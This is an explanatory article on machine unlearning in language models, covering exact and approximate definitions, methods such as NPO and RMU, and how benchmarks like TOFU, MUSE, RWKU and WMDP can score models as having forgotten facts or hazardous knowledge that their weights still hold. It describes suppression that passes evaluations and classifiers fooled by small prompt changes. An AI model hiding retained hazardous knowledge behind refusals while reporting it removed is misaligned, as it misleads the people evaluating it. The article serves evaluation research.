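# Why unlearning benchmarks for language models can miss leftover knowledge and derived capabilities

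## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. A large language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit the training text. Unlearning is difficult because no single weight holds a single document. A company can quickly delete a customer's record from its database, but *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) points out that this only keeps the record out of future models. It doesn't change models already trained on the record.

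Much of the early motivation was legal. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) starts with an email in which UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on those records. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, though how far it applies to trained models is still disputed. Developers of language models now also face demands over copyrighted books and over knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers could train a new model without the data, but for a large model that usually costs far too much. Researchers therefore look for a cheaper way to change the existing model, and for a way to tell whether the change worked.

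Many benchmarks test unlearning by asking about the deleted material and checking that the model no longer gives the right answer. This check can miss leftover knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, a birth year, a genre and parents with occupations, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then trained smaller models on these questions and answers. Because the authors are fictitious, anything a model knows about them came from this training. Suppose one author's birthplace is Lisbon. The trained model answers "Lisbon" when asked where she was born. After a developer runs an unlearning method on the model, it answers "I do not know" to the same question.

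Three different mechanisms could produce the same transcript. The weights may no longer connect this author with Lisbon. They may connect her with Lisbon exactly as before, but the model has also learned to produce a stock phrase whenever a question includes her name. Or the weights may be unchanged, and a filter outside the model replaces the answer with a polite one. A model that had never trained on her biography might well not answer "I do not know". It might guess fairly accurately, because GPT-4 was instructed to pick each name to suit the author's birthplace, and a Portuguese name narrows the possibilities.

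### The retrained model as the standard

D is the full training data. The forget set, F, is the part of D whose effect should be removed, and the retain set, R, is the rest. If the request covers 20 of the 200 TOFU authors, F has 400 question-answer pairs and R has 3,600. The original model is trained on all of D. The unlearned model is the output of the unlearning method, whether or not the method worked. The retrained reference is a model trained the same way as the original, but only on R.

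Unlearning is exact when the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference. Ginart and colleagues defined it this way for a single record, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it for a whole forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two training runs on the same R produce different weights, and neither result is the only correct one. An exact method has to produce each possible model as often as retraining would. Exactness is therefore a property of a procedure and can't be determined from one model's answers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, state explicitly that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not amount to exactness.

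Every learning method has one exact unlearning procedure for free, which is to throw the model away and retrain. Where deletion requests keep arriving and someone has to meet them promptly, that is hopeless, and Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, give this as their reason for settling for less. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within some chosen distance of each other, which one may measure on the weights or on the model's behaviour. A common version borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a computation's output. Write U for the unlearned model, V for the retrained reference and S for any set of possible models. Then:

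Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S] + δ

Pr[V ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

For any property a model might have, such as answering "Lisbon" to the birthplace question, the chance that unlearning yields a model with that property is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. When δ is zero and ε is small, the ratio of the two chances must stay close to one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain their version this way in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*.

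The second inequality is easy to overlook. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20 per cent of retraining runs would produce a model that guesses "Lisbon" from the author's name. Then between roughly 17 and 23 per cent of unlearning runs must also produce such a model. A method fails the definition if its models never guess "Lisbon" or if they always do.

For language models, all this is a goal and not yet a proven guarantee. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly all unlearning methods with proven guarantees are for supervised learning, where a model picks from a short list of labels, and do not carry over directly to models that generate text.

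### Three claims under one name

The claim that a model has unlearned a biography can mean three different things. It can mean that the model does not disclose the biography, so it does not give the content in answer to some set of prompts. It can mean that the model no longer holds the knowledge, so no fact remains that the model could still use, or that a cleverer question or a little further training could bring back. Any fact that does remain in this way is called residual knowledge. Or it can mean that the training influence of F is gone, so the model is the same as if it had never trained on F.

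Non-disclosure is compatible with the other two being false. The filter in front of an untouched model is the clean example, since the model behind it is still the original model. The people who build benchmarks know about the gap. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, and they caution that an unlearned model might keep the hazardous knowledge and simply refuse to answer. (They went on to look inside the model for it, which is more than a question-and-answer score can do.)

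Losing the knowledge isn't enough either. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics, and the developer later has to unlearn the solutions. Even if the unlearning method erases every problem and solution so completely that no test can recover any of them, the model may still be better at new problems than it would otherwise have been. Yoon and colleagues call this leftover skill a derived capability. It is a form of training influence, since the model has it only because it was trained on F.

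A leftover habit counts as a failure to unlearn only if the model would not have learned it from R alone. Training on the 20 forgotten TOFU authors may well have taught the model to answer in full, self-contained sentences. But training on the other 180 authors teaches the same habit, so the retrained reference has it too, and an unlearned model that keeps it has not failed to unlearn. With the mathematical solutions, R may contain nothing that would teach the model the same thing.

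Removing the influence of data does not guarantee that the other claims hold. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can remove every document containing a phone number, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that produces the number, because it has learned a lot about phone numbers in general. Likewise, an image generator retrained without the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still produce images that resemble him. And if a document in R mentioned that the author came from Lisbon, the retrained reference would answer "Lisbon", and so should a correctly unlearned model.

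*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning in levels. The lowest is behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the output under standard prompts. Above that, the knowledge inside the model is weakened but may still be partly recoverable. This ranking works well for distinguishing a model that withholds a fact from one that has lost it. It fits training influence less well, because a model can be free of F's influence and still know the fact.

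### What the methods optimise

Most unlearning methods briefly train the model further with an unusual objective, and that objective shows which of the three claims the method is meant to support. Nearly all of these methods add a second term to the objective to keep performance on R steady.

Gradient ascent tries to undo the effect of training on F by running ordinary training backwards. Training lowers the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, and gradient ascent raises that loss on F. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this soon wrecks the model. The loss has no upper limit, and the updates don't get weaker on examples the model has already stopped predicting, so the weights keep changing. In one sample from Maini and colleagues, a model trained with a variant of this method starts a sentence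 about an author's career and then repeats "running running running".

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a fix for gradient ascent. Preference training normally uses a better and a worse answer to each question, but NPO uses only the worse one, which here is the answer from F. It lowers the probability of that answer relative to the probability the original model gave it, and the updates weaken as this ratio drops. At one typical setting (β = 1), the updates start out as strong as those of gradient ascent and fall to about a fifth of that strength once the answer is ten times less likely. The model's output stays readable for much longer than under gradient ascent. NPO still optimises the probability of particular answers to particular prompts.

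Representation misdirection (RMU), which came out of the WMDP project, works on the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. At one chosen layer, it pulls the activations for text from F towards a single fixed random vector and keeps those for text from R close to their original values. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates this with a TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the activations for both parents land on the same random vector, the later layers cannot distinguish them, and the model has to give both the same occupation, or none. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which is why the model gives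 wrong or nonsensical answers.

Refusal training pairs each question in F with a new answer and raises the probability of that answer. In the TOFU experiments, the new answer is "I do not know" or one of about a hundred variants. The objective does not include the true answer, but its probability falls for those questions because probabilities sum to one and the refusal now has most of the total. Maini and colleagues, who included this method among their baselines, ask how anyone could tell from a model's abstaining that the information is no longer in it.

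A developer can use the same methods to give the model a substitute answer, for example by training it to place the author in Oslo or by changing the stored association more directly. An early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books used invented but plausible replacements of this kind. A model edited this way can resemble the retrained reference more than a model that refuses does, because a model that never saw the data may also give a plausible but false answer. But the retrained reference would spread its guesses over many cities, whereas the edited model has learned one specific false answer.

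Prompts and filters don't change the language model's weights. A developer can instruct the model not to discuss the author, or screen the questions going in and the answers coming out. Some of these systems do train a component, such as a classifier that spots forbidden questions, but not the language model itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole probably needs to have learned about what it withholds.

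Surveys disagree about where some of these methods belong. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or only to suppress it in the output. Yoon and colleagues also sort by intent, but they use five categories and separate all of them from machine unlearning proper.

| Method family | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
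| Gradient ascent | removal | output likelihood suppression |
| NPO | removal | output likelihood suppression |
| RMU | suppression | internal representation obfuscation |
| Refusal training | suppression | behavioural refusal |
| Substitute answers | suppression | knowledge editing |
| Prompts and filters | suppression | inference-time intervention |

The disagreement over the first two rows is smaller than it looks. Ren and colleagues say that gradient ascent aims at removal, but they also report that neither theory nor direct evidence shows that it removes the data's influence from a language model. Yoon and colleagues classify it by what its objective acts on, which is the probability of certain outputs. That seems the safer way to label a method, because a method can aim at removal without achieving it.

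### Keeping the word for removal

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No of Yonsei University argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. They think it should be reserved for removing the training influence of a precisely specified F, with success judged by closeness to a model retrained on R. When retraining isn't feasible, they want researchers to name the best available proxy and state what it fails to approximate.

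They accept the other goals but object to calling them unlearning. Much of the work given that name starts from a policy about what a model should or should not output, and someone must decide what the policy covers. If a model must forget Stephen King, does that include his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films? If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital? The training data doesn't determine the answers. A request to delete the data F leaves less to decide, because the correct behaviour is whatever a model trained on the remaining data R would do, even when that model is worse at something useful.

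Yoon and colleagues write that the most common sign of successful unlearning is that the model fails to produce the reference answer to questions about the deleted material. But a reference model retrained without F would often get part of such an answer right, by guessing or from what it learned elsewhere, so it would score somewhat above zero for overlap with the true answer. Treating lower scores as better therefore ranks a model that refuses every question, and so scores zero, above the retrained one. Researchers who tune their methods against this score will get better at making models withhold answers, whether or not they remove the influence of F.

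## What do the standard forget and retain scores measure?

Most of the evidence on unlearning in language models comes from a few benchmarks, so a flaw in their scoring affects many results. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers from 2024. In 82 per cent of them, researchers tested the model with one set of questions about what it should forget and another about what it should retain. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, accounted for 31 per cent of the papers.

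In TOFU, a model must forget the facts about 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors. The model learned these facts in a short final round of training, called fine-tuning, so a researcher can repeat that round on R to get a retrained reference with little compute. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does the same with real text. One of its forget sets is a collection of BBC news articles newer than the base model. The other is the Harry Potter books, which were not in the training data of the base model used for that task. In the Harry Potter task, R is a collection of fan-wiki pages about the series, so a model trained on R but not on the books should still be able to answer a fair number of questions about Hogwarts.

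*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets knowledge that ordinary models already have about 200 famous people. The developer gets a model and a name, such as Stephen King, but no F or R. Nobody could list every training document that contributed to the model's knowledge of King, so the reference model can't be trained, and any comparison would need a substitute. WMDP has the same gap. It supplies biology papers and code repositories for the unlearning method to use, but the target is hazardous knowledge from any part of the training data.

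| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Forget score | Retain score | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Forget quality (higher is better) | Model utility | Yes, as part of forget quality |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter books | Overlap with the true text and answers (lower is better); PrivLeak (near zero is better) | Overlap with true answers about R | Yes, but only PrivLeak uses it in the score |
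| RWKU | One famous person at a time, from a list of 200 | Overlap with true answers (lower is better) | Questions on neighbouring facts; five general tests | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge | Multiple-choice accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; MT-Bench, a chat test | No |

### Overlap with the true answer

The overlap score in all of this work is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the true answer, with gaps allowed. The recall version, which TOFU and RWKU use, divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the true answer. Suppose the true answer is "She was born in Lisbon, Portugal" and the model writes "She was born in Madrid, Spain". Four of the six words match, so the model scores 0.67 even though the city and country are both wrong,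 while "I do not know" would score 0.

Suppose F has ten questions, each with a six-word answer. The original model gets all ten right and averages 1. A model that refuses every question averages 0. The retrained reference was not trained on the answers, but it guesses two of them correctly from the author's name and genre, for 1 point each. On four more it gets half the words right but the fact wrong, for 0.5 each, and it misses the last four completely. Its average is (2 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.40. If lower is better, the model that refuses every question ranks above the retrained reference, even though the reference is the correct result.

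The 0.40 is hypothetical but realistic. Maini and colleagues tested two models before training them on the fictional authors, and the models scored 0.36 and 0.44. A retrained reference model would probably score somewhat higher, because it has learned from the data about the other authors how answers are usually phrased.

Ranking models by their distance from the reference's average would put these three in the right order, but it wouldn't be safe in general. A model that still answers four of the ten questions perfectly and refuses the other six also averages 0.40.

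MUSE has two overlap scores. For VerbMem, the model continues a passage from F after seeing its opening. For KnowMem, it answers questions about F. Lee and colleagues write that an ideal unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained reference on any measure, but they then count lower as better on both of these. On the news articles, the reference scored 20.8 out of 100 for continuations and 33.1 for answers. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO each scored 0.0 on both, but they also scored 0.0 on questions about R, so they would not be usable in practice. Lee and colleagues describe most methods as doing "exceptionally well" on VerbMem and KnowMem, often with scores below the reference's. *GROM* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method and tests it on MUSE, still treats less verbatim overlap as preferable, even below the reference's level.

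One of the methods Jin and colleagues tested in RWKU was a prompt instruction telling the model to behave as if it had forgotten a particular person. The instruction left the weights unchanged, yet on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 it gave the best forget score of any method compared. Average overlap fell from 79.6 to 12.8, and overlap on plain questions fell from 76.4 to 1.9. The instruction worked much less well on Phi-3, a smaller model. RWKU does not claim to match a retrained model, and the result is valid as a test of suppression, but it does not show that the knowledge was removed.

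RWKU's other probes detect some of this. Jin and colleagues also gave the models sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a word or phrase blanked out. After refusal training on the same Llama model, the question score was down to 13.4, but the fill-in-the-blank score had only dropped from 85.9 to 72.7, because the model had learned to decline questions and these sentences weren't questions.

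### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU is the only one of the four whose main forget score is a comparison with the retrained reference. It starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the true answer and several false answers in the same form. Write P(a | q) for the probability the model gives answer a to question q, and |a| for the answer's length in tokens. Raising the probability to the power 1/|a| gives a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't lose out. The truth ratio is then

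truth ratio = (average over the false answers of P(false | q)^(1/|false|)) / P(paraphrase | q)^(1/|paraphrase|)

If the model assigns "Her birthplace is Lisbon" a per-token probability of 0.60 and the versions with false cities an average of 0.06, the ratio is 0.1. A model with no information about her birthplace would have a ratio of around 1, so a higher ratio on F means more forgetting. Maini and colleagues use the paraphrase because training on one exact wording inflates the probability of that wording.

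The truth ratio can reveal leftover knowledge in a model that refuses to answer, even when its ROUGE score suggests it has forgotten. Suppose refusal training moves nearly all the probability to "I do not know", and both answer probabilities fall a hundredfold, to 0.006 and 0.0006. The model now never says "Lisbon", so its ROUGE score is 0, but its truth ratio is still 0.1. This is only a possibility, because refusal training needn't reduce both probabilities by the same factor.

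Later papers have changed the definition of the truth ratio. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also reports an inverted version, where higher means more confidence in the right answer. *Replay What Matters* (2026) multiplies the false answers' probabilities together and takes a root, whereas the original averages them. TOFU itself uses 1 minus the ratio, or 0 if that is negative, on questions the model should still answer. A higher truth ratio can therefore mean either more or less confidence in the right answer, depending on the formula.

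To measure forget quality, Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio on every question in F for both the unlearned model and the retrained reference, then run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two lists of ratios. The test compares two curves, one per model, that show the share of questions with a ratio of x or less for each value x. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the curves. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution.

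A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference. That is weak evidence when there are few questions. TOFU's smallest task covers two authors, so there are 40 questions on each side. The test rejects at significance level α when

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm))

where n and m are the numbers of questions. With α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.358. With n = m = 40, the second is √0.05 = 0.224. Their product is 0.304, so the two curves can be 0.30 apart before the test objects.

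Each question moves a curve by 1/40, so D has to be a multiple of 0.025, and the p-value can take only a few values:

| Largest gap, in questions out of 40 | D | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.766 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| 12 | 0.300 | 0.054 |
| 13 | 0.325 | 0.029 |

Suppose the retrained reference favours the true answer (a ratio below 1) on 14 of the 40 questions, by chance, and the unlearned model favours it on 26. If the curves are no further apart anywhere else, D is 12/40 and the p-value is 0.054. The unlearned model therefore passes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though it favours the true answer almost twice as often as a model that never saw the data. It would fail if it favoured the true answer on one more question.

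With 400 questions, as in TOFU's largest task, the critical gap shrinks to 0.096, and a gap of 0.30 would give a p-value far below one in a trillion. Forget quality on two authors therefore can't be compared with forget quality on twenty. Differences among high values don't mean much either. Maini and colleagues compared pairs of models that had never trained on a given set of 40 questions. One pair scored 0.99 and another scored 0.77, so an unlearning method that scores 0.99 hasn't beaten one that scores 0.77.

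Low values are more informative. On the two-author task, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama 2 ever scored above 0.01, so all four failed even this lenient test.

Forget quality has other blind spots. The curves don't record which question produced which ratio, so a model could keep one fact and lose a lucky guess elsewhere without moving its curve. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities, and so match the reference's ratios by accident. The choice of answer text matters too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends strongly on whether one scores the original answers or the paraphrases. (It also reports the logarithm of the p-value under the same name.)

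Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that use TOFU's questions but drop the comparison with the retrained reference, judging forgetting only by whether the model still reproduces the answer. Used this way, TOFU has the same problem as the other overlap scores.

### PrivLeak

MUSE does use its reference in one score. A membership-inference attack tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues use an attack called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the tokens in a text that the model finds least likely. A text from the training data tends to contain fewer surprises. They run the attack on F and on similar texts that no model in the experiment trained on, and summarise how well it separates the two with a number called the AUC. In their convention, an AUC near 0 means that F looks far more familiar than the unseen texts. At 0.5 the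 attack can't tell them apart, and near 1, F looks stranger than text the model has never seen. Then

PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained reference) / AUC of retrained reference

On the news articles, the reference had an AUC of 0.47, about what guessing would give. A strongly negative PrivLeak means that the method unlearned too little, and a strongly positive one means that it went too far. The original model scored −99.8. NPO with a retain term scored 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. Someone inspecting that model could tell that F had been in the training data, because the model assigns it an unusually low probability.

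This score improves on lower-is-better scoring because it penalises too much suppression as well as too little, but it compares two models using one number from one attack. Of the eight methods tested on the news articles, plain gradient ascent scored closest to zero, at 5.2, even though it produced one of the two models that could no longer answer anything. The score is also noisy. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob is sensitive to the choice of evaluation texts and can vary a lot between random samples.

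### Why retain scores don't repair the forget score

The usual reply to these objections is that nobody reads a forget score alone. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that produces gibberish will do badly on TOFU's other axis, model utility. This score combines three measures (the probability of the true answer, ROUGE-L recall and the flipped truth ratio) on three sets of questions (about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world). Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one bad result can lower it sharply. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31.

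Model utility can expose a broken model, but not an intact one whose answers are blocked. None of its nine component scores comes from the forget set F, so a filter that blocks questions about the forgotten authors leaves the original model's utility score unchanged. Thaker and colleagues built a filter like this for TOFU. It searches each question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and, if it finds one, replaces the output with an apology. On the two smaller tasks, it correctly handled every question, both those it should refuse and those it should answer. On the largest, it blocked 99.7 per cent of the forget questions, missing one question-answer pair that contained only the author's last name.

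A model may even get a higher retain score because its unlearning was incomplete. If it unlearns the worked solutions but keeps some of the mathematical skill it gained from them, it will beat the retrained reference on a general mathematics test, and a higher retain score counts as better.

Retain scores also depend on someone's decision about where the target ends. In RWKU, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes these neighbouring questions as RWKU's counterpart to R in TOFU. They serve that purpose in scoring, but the people who wrote them had to decide what the right answers are. With the prompt instruction that scored best on forgetting, the model's score on these questions fell from 90.7 to 55.7, while its MMLU score barely moved (65.7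 to 63.6). The drop shows that the instruction also made the model hold back on related topics, but it doesn't measure what the model still knew about King.

### What happens when the questions change slightly

Thaker and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on keeping forget questions and retain questions separate. They made only changes that an ordinary user might make, so they did not use jailbreaks or strange strings of characters.

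One test on TOFU put two questions in the same prompt, one about a forgotten author born in Astana and one about a retained author born in Accra. The retrained reference behaved as it should, inventing an answer to the first and correctly naming the second author. A model trained to refuse declined both. ECO, a method that uses a trained classifier to detect forbidden questions, let both through and named the forgotten author. Over many such pairs, the refusal-trained model and ECO both did much worse on the retained question than when it was asked alone, usually because they refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent, which looks weakest on the standard test, had the steadiest score here and hardly changed, though it started lower.

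The change for WMDP was smaller still. It replaced one wrong option in the MMLU questions that serve as the retain test with "SARS-CoV-2" and left the right answer in place. Overall accuracy fell by 12 per cent for the base model and by 27 per cent for the same model after RMU. On college biology, the drops were 2 and 20 per cent. The base model's drop shows that some of the loss comes from the general fragility of multiple-choice tests, but most of the gap in biology must come from the unlearning. The standard MMLU score did not reveal this effect because ordinary MMLU questions rarely mention the virus.

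They also looked at why ECO did so well on WMDP. The testing software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and many of the MMLU topic names contain the word "college", while the hazardous ones don't. ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the line, it sorted questions with 37 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Thaker and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and "actively misleading in the worst case". Their experiments support this for methods that work by recognising forbidden questions, but are less informative about what knowledge remains in the weights. When a model unlearned with RMU does badly on a question because it mentions "SARS-CoV-2", the score reflects damage to abilities the model should have kept, but doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge remains.

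### Testing the metrics

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested how well twelve of these metrics detect knowledge, using TOFU's twenty-author task and a Llama model with one billion parameters. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in various formats and wordings, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give the first group higher scores for knowledge. They defined a metric's "faithfulness" as the probability that it scores a random model from the first group above a random model from the second.

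They then took about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they excluded models that had lost more than a fifth of their utility and models that did not count as unlearned on that metric. They quantised the remaining models, which stores the weights with less precision and adds no information. Separately, they trained the remaining models a little further on F, and did the same with the retrained reference. A metric gets a lower robustness score if its classification of a model changes after quantisation, or if the knowledge it measures returns faster in the unlearned model than the reference learns it.

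| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to retraining on F | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction Strength ranked first overall. It measures how little of the true answer the model needs before it completes the rest word for word. Exact Memorisation ranked second. It is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding tokens. The truth ratio was the most faithful of the twelve. ROUGE put about one pair in five in the wrong order. The four membership-inference scores were mostly faithful but performed poorly under quantisation, which is a problem for PrivLeak because it depends on one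 of them.

The faithfulness figures probably overstate how well all of these metrics work. Nobody had trained the 30 models that had the knowledge to hide it. A metric can be very good at telling those models from ones without the knowledge and still wrongly score a model that has learned to refuse as lacking it. The robustness tests come closer to that case, but there the researchers don't know in advance which of the unlearned models still have the facts. The test also covers only one task and one small model, and every metric in it concerns the forgotten answers themselves, so it can't show whether any of the metrics would detect a leftover skill.

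Dorna and colleagues then ranked the unlearning methods, but their composite score had the same refuser problem. One of its three parts is a memorisation score, where higher means less knowledge. The retrained reference scored 0.31 and a variant of gradient ascent scored 0.97, so on this part alone the variant looks three times as good as the correct result. Unlike the memorisation score, the privacy part uses the reference, and it brought the variant down to last place. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, ranked first, with a memorisation score of 0.32, almost the same as the reference's. But the reference itself scored only 0.58 overall, against 0.53 for SimNPO, because it loses points for guessing.

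### Multiple choice against open answers on WMDP

WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25 per cent. That may well be too low a target for unlearning, because a model that never saw the hazardous papers could work out some answers from ordinary biology. Nobody can tell how much higher it would score unless they retrain a reference model with those papers left out.

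In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first posted in October 2025, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) examined what multiple-choice tests miss. They applied twelve unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using WMDP's biosecurity material, and had the models answer in their own words as well as by multiple choice. A separate language model judged whether each open-ended reply implied the correct answer. The entailment score is the share of replies that did, and it was 0.70 for the original model.

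| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP | Entailment score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

RMU and NPO look the same on multiple choice. In open answers, the RMU model still gave the right answer about one time in six, and the NPO model almost never did. NPO's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it removed more knowledge, because the model may have lost the ability to write coherently. In one example, both models switched from the correct option to the same wrong one. When asked to answer freely, the NPO model kept repeating "@nate", and the RMU model produced a grammatical but meaningless fragment. Fan and colleagues also looked at the scores each model gave to the letters A to D before choosing. NPO had pushed all four down to similarly low values, while RMU had kept roughly the original pattern but changed the order. They conclude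 that multiple choice can overstate success and hide a general collapse in the model's writing. NPO's losses were much larger on tests that require writing, such as following instructions or solving arithmetic problems, than on multiple-choice tests of general ability.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the judge with a larger one and with GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't depend on one particular judge. But the entailment score is another score where lower is better, and a model that outputs "@nate" gets close to a perfect 0. RMU's score of 0.16 is also hard to interpret. It could reflect hazardous knowledge that survived unlearning, or only what a model would get from general biology, and they had no retrained reference model to distinguish the two.

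## How can a model withhold a fact that its weights still carry?

A score computed from a model's answers is the same whether a fact has been removed from the weights or is still there but blocked from the output. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell these cases apart, and to do that they need some understanding of how a language model produces an answer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers (32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3). Each layer adds to a token's list rather than replacing it, so the list is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream.

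Layers add to the total through attention and neurons. Attention moves information between tokens. If the prompt is an author's name followed by "was born in", attention can bring information about the name to the word "in", where the model predicts the next word. Neurons then add to the total at each position separately. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how active the neuron is, and this often makes particular words more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that pushes the model towards "John" in two unrelated questions, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

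After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits, and the model turns them into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

P(w) = e^z(w) / (sum of e^z(v) over all tokens v)

The running total has the same format at every layer, so a researcher can apply this last conversion early, after layer 10 or layer 20, and see which token scores highest. This technique is called the logit lens. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, uses it to estimate the layer from which the right token ranks first and stays first. Earlier layers form the answer, and later layers only carry it to the output. The layer where this change happens varies by question.

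### Two places to block an answer

In a simplified example with four tokens, the logits after layer 20 are 7 for "Lisbon", 4 for "Madrid", 3 for "Oslo" and 2 for "I", the first word of "I do not know". An unlearning method could leave the first 20 layers unchanged and train the later layers to lower the "Lisbon" logit by 6 or raise the "I" logit by 8.

| What the late layers do | "Lisbon" | "Madrid" | "Oslo" | "I" |
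|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.0% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Lower "Lisbon" by 6 | 3.2% | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| Raise "I" by 8 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 95.0% |

Either change stops the model from saying "Lisbon", although the layers that form the answer work exactly as before. When the late layers promote a refusal, "Lisbon" is still about 20 times as likely as "Madrid", and TOFU's truth ratio would detect that gap. When the late layers suppress "Lisbon" itself, the truth ratio also misses the remaining knowledge, which is detectable only in earlier layers.

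A method can also interfere much earlier, for example by training the model to add a large, meaningless vector to the running total whenever the prompt is about a forgotten author. Later layers then receive input unlike anything they had in training, and the answer never forms. A logit lens would show no sign of "Lisbon" at any layer. But the weights that connect the author with Lisbon may be unchanged, in which case the model would give the answer again if the interference stopped. RMU's objective trains the model to do roughly this, by pulling activations for text from F towards a random vector.

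### Ranking the answers instead of picking a letter

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for these mechanisms in models that other people had unlearned and released. All of the unlearning targeted WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

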